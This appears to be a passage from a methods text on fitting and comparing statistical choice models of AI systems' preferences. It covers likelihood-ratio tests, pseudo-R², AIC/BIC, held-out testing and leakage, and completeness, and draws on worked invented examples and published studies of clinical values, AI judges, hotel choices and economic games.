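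## Measuring what each account adds to the fit

Once the choices pass these checks, a researcher can fit each account to them and score it by its log-likelihood. This is the sum, over all choices, of the natural logarithm of the probability that the choice model assigned to the option the system picked. A pick assigned 80% contributes −0.22 and one assigned 5% contributes −3.0, so confident mistakes lower the score most. The total is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that bring the total as close to zero as possible.

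A researcher can measure what an account adds by adding it to a model that already contains a rival account and checking how much the log-likelihood improves. An account that fits well alone can still add nothing if the rival makes much the same predictions.

### The logit and Thurstonian formulas

An account with several predictors needs a logit model with one term for each:

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = c + b₁(x₁A − x₁B) + b₂(x₂A − x₂B) + …

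Here x₁ might be a task's usefulness and x₂ its potential for harm, and c is again the bias towards the option listed first. The Bradley–Terry model is the version without features, in which every item has a utility u of its own:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

In a Thurstonian model, an item's utility varies from one occasion to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the system picks whichever option happens to have the higher value. As Mazeika and colleagues write it,

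P(A) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

If every item has the same σ, the logit and Thurstonian models make almost the same predictions. With matching scales, a utility gap of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of being chosen in the logit model and 72% in the Thurstonian model. The predictions differ mainly when the gap is large. At a gap of 4, the worse option has a 1.8% chance in the logit model and 0.9% in the Thurstonian model, and a researcher would need thousands of choices between such unequal options to tell which is right.

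Letting σ vary between items has a much larger effect. Suppose two tasks have means 1 apart. If both have a σ of 0.5, the system picks the better one 92% of the time, but if one has a σ of 2, the rate falls to 69%. A Bradley–Terry model could match that rate only by moving the two utilities closer together, which would change its predictions for every other pair containing either task.

This flexibility requires more parameters. For 50 items, the Bradley–Terry model has 49 free utilities, since the researcher can set one to zero. The Thurstonian model has a mean and a spread for every item, which leaves 98 free parameters after the researcher fixes one of each to set the scale.

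### A ladder of nested models

One model is nested in another if fixing some of the larger model's parameters, usually at zero, produces the smaller model. For example, setting b₂ to zero in the logit formula removes harm from the model. In a series of nested models, comparing each model with the next larger one tests one claim. The table assumes 50 items, an account with two features and a rival with one.

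| Model | Parameters | What the step up to this model tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | (starting point) |
| Option order | 1 | Whether position affects the choices |
| Order and one account's features | 3 | Whether the account explains anything beyond position |
| Order and both accounts' features | 4 | Whether the second account adds to the first |
| Order and a free utility for every item | 1 + 49 | Whether the system favours some items for reasons outside both accounts |
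| Order and a free probability for every pair | 1 + 1,225 | Whether any single ranking suffices |

The feature models are nested in the free-utility model because they also assign one utility to each item, but they must calculate it from the features. The gap in fit between the two shows how much of the system's ranking the accounts leave unexplained.

This nesting holds only if the predictor is a property of the task. When the user or persona varies, the accounts based on pleasing the user and on personas can fit better than any model with one utility per task. The model that nests these accounts has a separate set of utilities for each user or persona.

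The last step, from the Bradley–Terry model to a free probability for every pair, adds 1,225 − 49 = 1,176 parameters. These would be necessary if the system's preferences formed loops, but the Bradley–Terry model could also fail because one item has an unusually wide spread, even if the system has a single ranking. Repeating the step with a Thurstonian model separates the two cases. If that model's 98 parameters fit about as well as a free probability for every pair, the Bradley–Terry model failed because of the spread rather than loops.

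This step also needs repeated answers, because with one answer per pair the largest model fits perfectly whatever the system chooses. Even with five or ten answers per pair, standard significance tables are unreliable for so many parameters. It is safer to simulate many sets of choices from the fitted utilities and count how often the largest model fits better than the free utilities by at least as much as it did in the real data.

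### The likelihood-ratio test

Adding a parameter never lowers the best log-likelihood. Even a useless one raises it slightly, because the fitting adapts to chance patterns in the data. The likelihood-ratio test compares the actual improvement with what useless parameters would produce:

LR = 2 × (LL of the larger model − LL of the smaller model)

If the d extra parameters have no effect, LR follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom in large samples. Its average is d, so each useless parameter raises the log-likelihood by about half a point. With one extra parameter, LR exceeds 3.84 by chance 5% of the time. With 1,176 extra parameters, LR would average 1,176, so a value of 1,100 on the last step of the ladder would be no evidence against a single ranking.

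A small p-value means the improvement is hard to attribute to chance, but the improvement may still be small, because with enough choices even a trivial effect becomes significant.

### Pseudo-R², AIC and BIC

McFadden's pseudo-R² measures the size of the improvement:

pseudo-R² = 1 − LL of the model / LL of the baseline

The pseudo-R² is 0 for a model that predicts no better than the baseline and 1 for a model that gives every observed choice a probability of 100%. It is not the share of choices the model gets right, and the noise ceiling can keep it far below 1. For a system that picks its favourite 80% of the time on every pair, the ceiling is only 0.28 against a coin-toss baseline, so a value of 0.23 would be close to the best possible.

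Pseudo-R² also depends on which pairs the researcher used. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, reduced the number of calls by choosing new pairs whose estimated utilities were close or whose items had appeared in few comparisons. Even the correct model predicts choices between close pairs barely better than a coin toss, so pseudo-R² will be lower on them than on random pairs from the same system. They also describe an optional final step that uses the fitted model's confident predictions in place of answers for pairs the system was never asked about. Counting those predictions as choices would inflate any measure of fit, because the model would be tested partly on its own output.

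The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) combine fit and complexity in one number. With K parameters and n choices,

AIC = −2LL + 2K

BIC = −2LL + K ln(n)

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. On average, a useless parameter raises the log-likelihood of the choices used for fitting by half a point and lowers that of new choices by half a point, which creates a gap of one point per parameter. AIC's penalty corrects for this gap, and is two points per parameter because AIC doubles the log-likelihood. BIC's penalty grows with the number of choices and reaches 6.9 points per parameter at 1,000 choices, so BIC favors simpler models than AIC does.

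Neither criterion requires the models to be nested, but both models must be fitted to the same choices. Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) warn in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance* against comparing log-likelihoods, AIC or BIC across datasets, because these depend on the sample size and the number of options. Dropping the refusals for one account and keeping them for another would therefore make the comparison meaningless.

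Muñoz and colleagues also point out that the log-likelihood uses only the probability of the option that was picked. With two options, that probability determines the other. When refusals or ties are a third outcome, the log-likelihood ignores how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose two accounts give a refusal a probability of 60% whenever the system refuses, but one puts the remaining 40% on the risky task and the other puts it on the safe task. Their log-likelihoods on these pairs are identical. They propose a table of average predicted probabilities, with one row for each outcome that occurred, and found that models with similar log-likelihoods could have very different tables. Such a table would reveal an account that regularly gives the risky task a high probability when the system refuses.

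### Testing rivals against a combined model

A likelihood-ratio test can't directly compare two accounts unless one is nested in the other, and rival accounts rarely are. For example, no value of the coefficient on human popularity turns an imitation model into a model of helpfulness and harm. But both models are nested in a combined model that contains all their predictors. The researcher fits account A, account B and the combined model, then compares the combined model with B alone to test what A adds, and with A alone to test what B adds.

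| A adds to B | B adds to A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Each account has information that the other lacks |
| Yes | No | B has no detectable contribution of its own, and whatever success it had alone came from its overlap with A |
| No | Yes | A has no detectable contribution of its own |
| No | No | The accounts overlap too much to separate, or neither explains the choices |

In the last case, comparing each account with the order-only model shows which explanation is right. If both accounts predict the choices clearly better than that model, the tasks were badly chosen, and the researcher needs new ones for which the accounts predict different choices. If neither does, both accounts have failed to explain the choices.

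When both accounts improve the fit, the interpretation still depends on the sizes and signs of the coefficients. If the imitation account predicts that popular tasks win more often, but popularity has a negative coefficient in the combined model, the better fit is evidence against the account. Measurement error can also make an account seem to contribute when it doesn't. Suppose the system chooses only by usefulness, but the raters' usefulness scores are noisy. Because popularity is correlated with true usefulness, it will account for some of the variation that the scores miss, and the imitation account will wrongly appear to explain some of the choices. Having more raters score each task reduces the problem.

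Moshe Ben-Akiva and Joffre Swait published a direct test for non-nested models in 1986. It compares the models' adjusted pseudo-R² values, which subtract the number of parameters from the log-likelihood before dividing by the baseline. The test puts an upper limit on the probability of seeing a gap this large if the model with the lower value were correct. It can show that one account fits better than the other, but not whether the worse account still adds something, so the combined model is usually more informative.

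A nested logit is a model for choices among three or more options. Its nests are groups of similar options, which has nothing to do with one model being nested in another. If a system can write either of two poems or format a spreadsheet, and the user withdraws one poem, most of that poem's share of the choices will probably go to the other poem. An ordinary logit model would divide that share between the remaining options in proportion to their existing shares, while a nested logit allows for the poems' similarity. Researchers who compare nested models of choices between two options don't need a nested logit.

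### An invented example with 1,000 choices

Suppose a system makes 1,000 choices between pairs of tasks. Account A attributes the choices to training and has two features, raters' scores for helpfulness and harm. Account B uses the system's stated preferences and has one feature, the system's own rating of each task from 1 to 10. A coin-toss model gives every choice a probability of one half, so its log-likelihood is 1,000 × ln 0.5 = −693.1. The log-likelihoods of the other models are made up.

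| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Pseudo-R² | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | −693.1 | 0 | 1,386.3 | 1,386.3 |
| Order | 1 | −660 | 0.048 | 1,322.0 | 1,326.9 |
| Order and A | 3 | −540 | 0.221 | 1,086.0 | 1,100.7 |
| Order and B | 2 | −575 | 0.170 | 1,154.0 | 1,163.8 |
| Order, A and B | 4 | −534 | 0.230 | 1,076.0 | 1,095.6 |

Both accounts fit far better than order alone, and A fits better than B. Adding B to A gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2 × (540 − 534) = 12.0 on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.0005. Adding A to B gives 82 on two degrees of freedom, with a p-value close to zero. The combined model also has the lowest AIC and BIC. By these tests, each account improves the fit when added to the other.

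The contributions are very unequal, though. Adding B to a model that already includes A raises pseudo-R² by only 0.009. Dividing a model's log-likelihood by the number of choices and undoing the logarithm gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that it assigned to the option the system picked. This is 58.3% for A alone and 58.6% for the combined model. Once the helpfulness and harm scores are known, the system's own ratings would hardly change anyone's prediction.

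The combined pseudo-R² of 0.230 divides into four parts:

- 0.048 from option order
- 0.059 that only A explains (the combined model minus the model with order and B)
- 0.009 that only B explains (the combined model minus the model with order and A)
- 0.114 that either account could explain

The shared part is the largest, and we can't assign it to either account from the fit. Training may have given the system its tastes, which it reports accurately, or the system may rate tasks by how helpful they sound, regardless of which it would choose. A researcher who fitted only B would report a gain of 0.123 over order and might conclude that the system's self-reports are a good guide to its choices, although the raters' scores also provide over 90% of that gain. Adding tasks that the system rates highly but the raters find useless, or the reverse, would shrink the shared part and make the comparison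 more decisive.

Pseudo-R² also depends on the baseline. Measured against the order-only model, the pseudo-R² of the model with order and A is 1 − 540/660 = 0.182 rather than 0.221. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't compare pseudo-R² values from two studies without knowing each study's baseline.

### Repeated answers are not separate evidence

The p-value of 0.0005 assumes 1,000 independent choices. Suppose those choices are ten answers to each of 100 pairs. If the system likes one limerick for a reason neither account covers, all ten answers to the pair containing it will deviate from the models' predictions in the same direction. Those ten answers then contain much less information about the accounts than answers to ten different pairs would.

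Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For m answers per pair and a correlation ρ between the unexplained parts of answers to the same pair,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten answers and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 156 independent ones. Dividing the likelihood-ratio statistic by 6.4 reduces it from 12.0 to about 1.9 and raises the p-value from 0.0005 to about 0.17. There is no longer significant evidence that the system's ratings add anything to the training features. A's contribution remains significant. Its statistic falls from 82 to 12.8, with a p-value of about 0.002.

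The correction also changes the AIC and BIC results. On the reduced scale, adding B lowers −2LL by 1.9, slightly less than AIC's penalty of 2 and well below BIC's penalty of about 5 for 156 choices, so A alone now scores better on both.

Dividing by the design effect is a rough correction that suits predictors that stay the same across repeats of a pair, such as ratings of the tasks. Option order changes between repeats, so its test needs much less correction, if any. A more exact method is to draw whole pairs at random with replacement, keeping all ten answers for each, refit the models to many such samples, and see how much the coefficients vary. Even this understates the uncertainty if a few tasks appear in many of the pairs, because an odd feature of one task then affects every pair that includes it.

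Asking about 1,000 different pairs once each would have avoided most of the problem with the same number of queries. Estimating the noise ceiling still requires some repeats, but they can come from a small subset of the pairs.

### Equal weights in clinical decisions

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used a likelihood-ratio test to examine the values behind medical advice. They gave 12 systems 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, such as keeping a very premature baby on a ventilator, as the parents wish, or offering comfort care. The researchers labelled each recommendation as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or not affecting (0) each of four values that medical ethicists often use: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The predictors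 in their logit model were the differences between the two recommendations on each value.

The smaller model gave all four values the same weight, so it had one parameter. The larger model had four, so the test comparing them had three degrees of freedom. The test rejected equal weights at the 5% level for 10 of the 12 systems, all except Ernie 4.5 VL and Mistral Large. The researchers also gave the dilemmas to 25 physicians, and the test rejected equal weights for 11 of them.

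This test measures only whether some of the four values count for more than others. A system that passes it still has values, since under equal weights it would tend to choose the recommendation that promotes more of the four and violates fewer.

The test doesn't show that the systems have more definite priorities than the physicians, because each physician answered every case once and each system answered ten times. The test counted all ten answers as separate trials, even though in the median system 82% of cases produced the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. If a system always repeated itself, its likelihood-ratio statistic would be ten times what one answer per case would give. A statistic of 0.79, well within chance, would become 7.9 and pass the 5% threshold of 7.81. Fitting the systems to one answer per case would show how many of the ten rejections depend on the repeats.

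The labels add another uncertainty. When other physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, the value with the largest weight stayed the same for only six of the 12 systems. It may therefore be easier to show that the weights are unequal than to show which value has the largest one. The prompts also told the systems to answer as an experienced physician, so the weights may reflect that role rather than the systems' default persona.

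### Language and fluency in AI judges

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and most of these judges favour answers in English over answers in other languages. Judges also tend to favour text with low perplexity, which is text they can predict easily. Most training text is in English, so the preference for English could be just a preference for familiar text. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two nested models.

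They gave the judges multiple-choice questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and recorded how much more probable each judge made one answer than the other. Their smaller model explained this preference by the difference in perplexity between the answers. The larger model added a term for each of 14 languages paired with English. Because the outcome was continuous, not a choice, they used linear regression, with ordinary R² (the share of variance explained) in place of pseudo-R² and an F-test in place of the likelihood-ratio test.

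Perplexity's correlation with the preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so it explained 9–16% of the variance. Adding language improved the fit significantly, most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. Familiarity with the text, as this study measured it, therefore doesn't fully explain the judges' preference against answers in Yoruba.

The size of the increase in R² is more informative here than its significance, because the researchers started with 11,478 questions in every language. With 10,000 answers, a single language term that raised R² from 0.150 to 0.151 would give an F of about 12 and a p-value below 0.001.

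Measurement error is a more serious concern. A correct answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently. To reduce this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in each judge's own style, but they couldn't check the results by hand. They acknowledge that noise in the perplexity scores could make language look more important than it is. If the rewriting worked worst in languages with little training text, that would produce the pattern they found, with the largest addition for Yoruba.

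They also tested how much language adds to a model with perplexity, but did not fit a model with language alone. Comparing rival accounts requires both tests. Without the second, the results don't show how much perplexity adds to language or how much of the fit the two share.

### High pseudo-R² values for hotel rooms

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) report much higher pseudo-R² values than the one in the invented example. They told AI systems to choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price. They then fitted a logit model with these seven attributes and a constant for the option's position. The pseudo-R², averaged over both option orders, was 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At these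 values, the logit model typically assigned a probability of at least 77%, 87% and 95%, respectively, to the room the system picked.

Several features of the design favour a high value. The prompts described every room by these seven attributes and nothing else, so the model's predictors covered almost everything that differed between the options. A study of poems and spreadsheets has no such complete list of attributes. The temperature was zero, so the answers contained little random noise. The researchers also fitted and scored the model on the same choices, because they wanted to explain those choices and not to predict new ones. With eight parameters and 240 choices, this probably inflates the fit only a little, but it doesn't test whether the weights would predict choices between other rooms.

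Reusens and colleagues used a model with only the constant as their baseline. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for a system with a strong position bias. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, so the constant-only model already predicts its choices perfectly. That leaves nothing to explain, and the pseudo-R² formula divides zero by zero. If the baseline were a coin toss, a model with nothing but option order would have a pseudo-R² of 1. Reusens and colleagues left this system and three other small ones out of their main results because of position bias, very low pseudo-R² values or coefficients that implied a preference for higher prices.

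A perfect fit also causes problems. When the prompt described the user as a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the cheaper room every time. The fitted model matches such choices better as the coefficient on price grows, so the best value is infinite and the estimate never converges. The researchers instead reported that price alone determined the choice, which is more useful than any coefficient. When the fit is perfect only because there are too few choices, a penalty on large coefficients keeps the estimates finite. Chandak and colleagues used two such penalties to check their value weights, and a mild penalty changed the weights very little.

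A high pseudo-R² also doesn't guarantee that the weights reflect a stable preference. Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied a willingness to pay about HK$1,874 more for a room with club access when the prompt mentioned the breakfast and evening cocktails served there, but only HK$864 more when it didn't. A logit model can fit both sets of choices well because its coefficients adjust to each wording.

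## Testing the accounts on unseen choices

Predicting choices that weren't used to fit an account is a harder test of it than matching the choices that were. How much harder depends on whether only the answer is new, or also the pairing, the tasks, the situation or the question format.

### What to hold out

| What is new in the test | What a model needs to predict it | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
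| Another answer to the same question | A record of earlier answers | The system answers consistently |
| A new pair of familiar items | A utility for each item | The choices follow a ranking |
| New items | Features that predict an item's utility | The account explains at least part of the ranking |
| A new scenario, such as another user, persona or set of payoffs | A rule for how the situation affects the choice | The account covers more than one situation |
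| A new instrument | Preferences that don't depend on the format | The account isn't limited to one way of asking |

Models that fit a separate utility for each item predict choices between new pairs of those items well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations of system and subject area. But these utilities come entirely from each item's past wins and losses, so they cannot predict choices involving an animal or policy left out of the fitting. Chawla and colleagues' mixture of rankings has the same limit, because each ranking needs a score for every item.

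An account based on features can predict choices between items the system has never seen. Suppose the fitted coefficient on helpfulness is 1.5 per point. If raters score one new task a point higher on helpfulness than another, and both are harmless, the account predicts an 82% chance that the system will choose the higher-scoring task.

Holding out tasks uses up data quickly. If a researcher sets aside 10 of 50 tasks, 780 of the 1,225 pairs contain only familiar tasks, 400 contain one new task, and just 45 contain two. Holding out each of five groups of ten in turn raises the total number of pairs with two new tasks to 225. Splitting the pairs at random avoids this loss but gives a much easier test, because nearly every task in the test pairs also appears in the training pairs.

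Biologists have run into the same problem. *SPRINT*, a paper on predicting which proteins interact, reports Park and Marcotte's finding that prediction programs scored significantly higher when the test pairs contained proteins from the training data. In nearly all the earlier test sets, both proteins in a pair had appeared in the training data. Such pairs made up only 19.2% of a large database of human protein interactions, so the published scores were a poor guide to how the programs would do on other pairs.

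Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026) show in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* that a model may need to learn very little to pass the easy test. In predicting which drugs act on which proteins, a baseline that ignored the drug and used only each protein's record of known interactions did about as well as an advanced model. When they balanced the test cases so that every drug and protein had about as many positive cases as negative ones, baselines of this kind fell close to chance, and the advanced model's performance also dropped sharply.

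The equivalent baseline for preferences picks whichever task has won more of its past comparisons. Past wins are legitimate evidence of a task's utility, but they don't explain why the system likes the task. An account that only matches this baseline on familiar tasks may not explain this either. The risk is greatest for accounts with very detailed features, such as a numerical summary of a task's full text, because these features can identify each task and let the model memorize its record. Near-duplicates create the same problem. A limerick about a dog is hardly a new task if the training data includes one about a cat, so it is safer to hold out whole topics.

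New scenarios are the natural test for accounts that depend on the situation. A researcher could fit the account based on pleasing the user to choices made for some users and test it on choices made for others. New instruments are usually a harder test, since Hung found almost no correlation between some formats. An account may also rank the options correctly under a new instrument but predict the wrong probabilities, because noisier answers move the probabilities closer to an even split. Re-estimating the coefficient b on a few choices from the new instrument corrects for this. The researcher should make this correction for every account and also report the uncorrected scores.

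### Repeats that leak the answer

Suppose a system answers each of 100 questions ten times and picks its favourite option 80% of the time on every question. A researcher pools the 1,000 answers and holds out a random fifth of them. For a typical question, eight answers end up in the training data and two in the test data.

A table that counts how often the system picked each option in training can now predict the test answers. If the researcher adds one imaginary answer for each option, to avoid predictions of 0% or 100%, the table's expected log loss is about 0.54. That is close to the noise ceiling of 0.50 and much better than the 0.693 from giving each option a 50% chance. But for any question outside the 100, the table is no better than a coin toss. An account with enough adjustable parameters can benefit from the repeats in the same way, but the benefit is harder to notice.

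*Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification*, a paper on extracting facts from medical abstracts, describes this kind of split, which puts examples from the same document on both sides, as the most common cause of leakage. For preferences, the solution is to keep every answer to a pair on the same side, including both orders and all rewordings. If the counting table then predicts the test data better than a 50/50 prediction would, some of the answers have leaked.

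A researcher can also let the test choices influence an account by looking at all the choices before selecting the features, or by trying 20 versions of the account on the test data and reporting the best one.

### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy is the share of choices in which the system picked the option that the model gave the higher probability. It doesn't depend on how confident the model was, but log loss and the Brier score do. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the chosen option, 0 for the others) for each choice, then averages these totals over all choices. Muñoz and colleagues describe it as increasingly popular among choice modellers. Both scores are best, on average, when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The table shows three predictions for an option that the system picks 80% of the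 time.

| Predicted probability | Accuracy | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 80% | 0.638 | 0.445 | 25 points too low |
| 80% | 80% | 0.500 | 0.320 | Exact |
| 95% | 80% | 0.640 | 0.365 | 15 points too high |

Accuracy is the same for all three predictions. Log loss is clearly best for the correct prediction but almost the same for the timid and overconfident ones. The Brier score is better for the overconfident prediction than for the timid one because the overconfident prediction is closer to 80%. Unlike the Brier score, log loss has no upper limit. A single choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9 to the total, as much as ten choices predicted at 50%.

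Calibration shows whether an account's probabilities are too high or too low. The researcher groups the predictions, for example all those between 70% and 80%, and checks how often the system picked the option in question. If it did so 90% of the time, the account's probabilities are too low in that range. However, a model that gives every option a 50% chance can be well calibrated and still useless. Muñoz and colleagues warn that comparing overall shares is an even weaker test, because errors on individual choices can cancel out. A model could get every choice between poems and spreadsheets wrong and still predict the right total number of poems.

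Log loss is the best main score for comparing accounts, because the accounts predict probabilities and are fitted by minimizing log loss. Accuracy and calibration help explain differences in log loss. If two accounts are equally accurate but one has lower log loss, that account may have better-calibrated probabilities rather than a better idea of what the system prefers.

### The invented example on 500 new choices

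In the invented example, account A used raters' scores for helpfulness and harm, and account B used the system's own ratings of the tasks. Suppose the researcher collects 500 choices between pairs of new tasks and tests both models on them without refitting the coefficients. The last column gives the share of the attainable gain, which is each model's improvement over a coin toss as a fraction of the gap between a coin toss and the noise ceiling.

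| Model | Log loss on the 1,000 fitted choices | Log loss on the 500 new choices | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0% |
| Order | 0.660 | 0.662 | 15% |
| Order and A | 0.540 | 0.551 | 67% |
| Order and B | 0.575 | 0.590 | 48% |
| Order, A and B | 0.534 | 0.553 | 66% |
| Noise ceiling | | 0.480 | 100% |

For account A, the share is (0.693 − 0.551) / (0.693 − 0.480) = 67%.

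Every fitted model does slightly worse on the new choices, as expected. The combined model, which adds the system's own ratings to A, had a log loss 0.006 lower than A's on the fitted choices. That improvement looked highly significant before the correction for repeated answers, but on new tasks the combined model's log loss is 0.002 higher than A's. This is about what a useless predictor would do. With a design effect of 6.4, adding one predictor whose true coefficient is zero would raise the log loss on new choices by about 0.003 on average.

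The system's ratings alone capture almost half of the attainable gain on tasks not used in the fitting, so they do help predict its choices. They add no predictive value beyond the raters' scores, but account B would still be worth using if the raters were unavailable.

A difference of 0.002 needs a margin of error. Both models are tested on the same 500 choices, and a choice that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so the researcher should calculate the difference in log loss on each choice and average these differences. But the choices are not independent, because they reuse the same tasks. If they cover 500 different pairs of 40 new tasks, each task appears 25 times on average.

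Resampling by item allows for this. The researcher draws 40 tasks at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each choice then gets a weight equal to the number of times its first task was drawn multiplied by the number of times its second task was drawn. The researcher calculates the weighted average difference and repeats the process several thousand times to get a range of possible results.

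Suppose 95% of the results for the combined model's log loss minus A's lie between −0.003 and 0.007. The ratings could then improve predictions slightly, make no difference or worsen them slightly. If the range for B minus A is 0.014 to 0.064, A predicts better than B, and the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of tasks. Resampling the 500 choices one by one would make these ranges too narrow.

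Scenarios need the same treatment when they vary. If a system makes five decisions in each of 100 games, the researcher should resample whole games, keeping each game's five decisions together.

The shares in the table also depend on the ceiling, which is an estimate. A's share would be 74% if the true ceiling were 0.500 and 61% if it were 0.460. The ranking of the accounts would stay the same because the same ceiling applies to all of them.

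### Completeness

Economists call this share *completeness*. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define it as

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

They introduced the completeness measure because raw accuracy is hard to interpret. An accuracy of 55% would be remarkable for predicting whether a stock will rise or fall from its past returns, but terrible for predicting the Earth's movement from the positions of the Sun and planets. In their tests, cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of how people value gambles, was 95% complete even though its mean squared error of 67.38 sounds large. The best model of how people misjudge randomness was only 24% complete.

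Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table that gives the best single prediction for all cases with the same features. They trained the table and the theories on nine tenths of the data, scored them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth. The method needs many observations for each combination of features, because a table with one or two observations per entry mostly records noise.

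Their ceiling depends only on the features a model already uses, whereas the noise ceiling of 0.480 in the invented example allows a separate prediction for each pair. A lookup table for account A would contain only helpfulness and harm scores, so it would have to make the same prediction for any two pairs with the same scores. Suppose the table reached a log loss of 0.540 on the new choices. Account A would then be 93% complete given its own features, although it captures only 67% of what is predictable about the choices. A better formula for combining helpfulness and harm could recover only 0.011 of the 0.071 that separates A from the noise ceiling. Recovering the rest would take new features, such as tedium. Fudenberg and colleagues propose the measure partly to show whether researchers should improve a model or look for new information.

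Like pseudo-R², completeness depends on the choices tested and on the baseline. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the same model can be more complete on one set of experiments than on another. In the example, A's completeness falls from 67% to 61% and B's from 48% to 40% when the baseline is the order-only model instead of a coin toss.

A very flexible theory can score high on completeness because it can fit almost any data. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that machine-learning algorithms usually score well for this reason. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports completeness together with restrictiveness, a measure of how badly a model fits invented data. For preferences, a researcher could generate many random rankings of 50 tasks and fit each account to them. An account with two features would fit most of these rankings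 poorly, so its success on a real system would be informative. An account that describes a character with 45 adjustable traits would fit almost any ranking. Testing on new items penalizes such an account if the traits captured noise, but a researcher can measure restrictiveness without any choices from the system.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) draws a related distinction between two measures. Ordinary completeness scores a theory at its best-fitting parameters, however many bad settings it also allows. Probabilistic completeness scores all of the theory's predictions, weighting each by the probability the theory assigned to it. The account based on an assistant character would probably do much worse on the second measure, because some descriptions of the Assistant imply that it enjoys menial work and others that it resents it, a disagreement that is hidden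 when the character is fitted to the choices.

### Preferences and mistakes in three games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) report the fullest comparison of this kind on real systems in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, three systems whose developers publish the trained parameters. Each system played three games with a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed the partner's rule. A game lasted one to five rounds, and in every round each player received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

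In the public goods game, the number was a contribution. Each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but, when both players had the same rate of return, more than one to the two players together. In the collective-risk dilemma, the players risked losing part of what they had kept if their joint contributions fell below a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they drew on a shared stock that gave lower returns when overused and could collapse. The choices also changed an environmental score, which the prompt reported separately from the money.

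Abels and colleagues wrote 24 profiles instructing the system what to care about, such as only its own earnings, only the environment, or its partner's earnings and equality. A control condition had no such instructions. For each game, they created 500 scenarios with different returns, partners and stakes. Under every profile, each system played 100 of the scenarios ten times and the other 400 once, for a total of about 315,000 games.

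Their choice model has two parts. The utility function describes what the system values:

U = (1/10) × { m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE }, with m + |q| + v = 1

X is the system's money, Y the partner's money and E the environmental score. The weights m, q and v divide the system's concern among money, equality and the environment. A negative q means the system prefers inequality. Altruism, a, is the partner's share of the concern for money, from 0 (entirely selfish) to 1 (entirely selfless).

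For example, suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.7 tokens to each player. Contributing one token then costs the system 0.3 and earns the partner 0.7. A system that cares only about money benefits from contributing in the last round if −0.3(1 − a) + 0.7a is positive, or when a is above 0.3.

The other part of the choice model allows for mistakes. It has five parameters.

| Parameter | What it describes | Value for a perfect decision-maker |
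|---|---|---|
| Precision, β | How reliably the system picks actions of higher value | Infinite |
| Discounting, δ | How much weight later rounds receive | 1 |
| Short-sightedness, ω | How often the system considers only the current round | 0 |
| Repetition, r | A tendency to repeat (or avoid) the previous action | 0 |
| Lapses, ε | How often it picks at random | 0 |

The formula first turns the value Q of each action into a probability proportional to e^(βQ + r), where r counts only for the action that repeats the last one. It does this once with values that look ahead to the end of the game and once with values for the current round only. Then it mixes the two:

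P(action) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_far-sighted + ωP_short-sighted] + ε/11

To test the model, Abels and colleagues divided the scenarios into four groups, fitted the parameters on three and predicted the choices in the fourth, rotating through all four. They kept every round and repetition of a scenario in the same group, along with scenarios that differed only in the size of the environmental stakes, so that the model wasn't tested on near-duplicates of the scenarios used to fit it.

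### Instructions compared with fitted preferences

In one version of the persona account, the instructions fix the predictor in advance. If the system played its character faithfully, its weights would be the ones in the profile. Abels and colleagues compared the full model with four simpler versions of it.

| Simpler model | Preferences | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect obedience | As instructed | None |
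| Obedience with imprecise choices | As instructed | Precision fitted |
| Obedience with all kinds of mistakes | As instructed | All five parameters fitted |
| Perfect pursuit of its own weights | Fitted | None |

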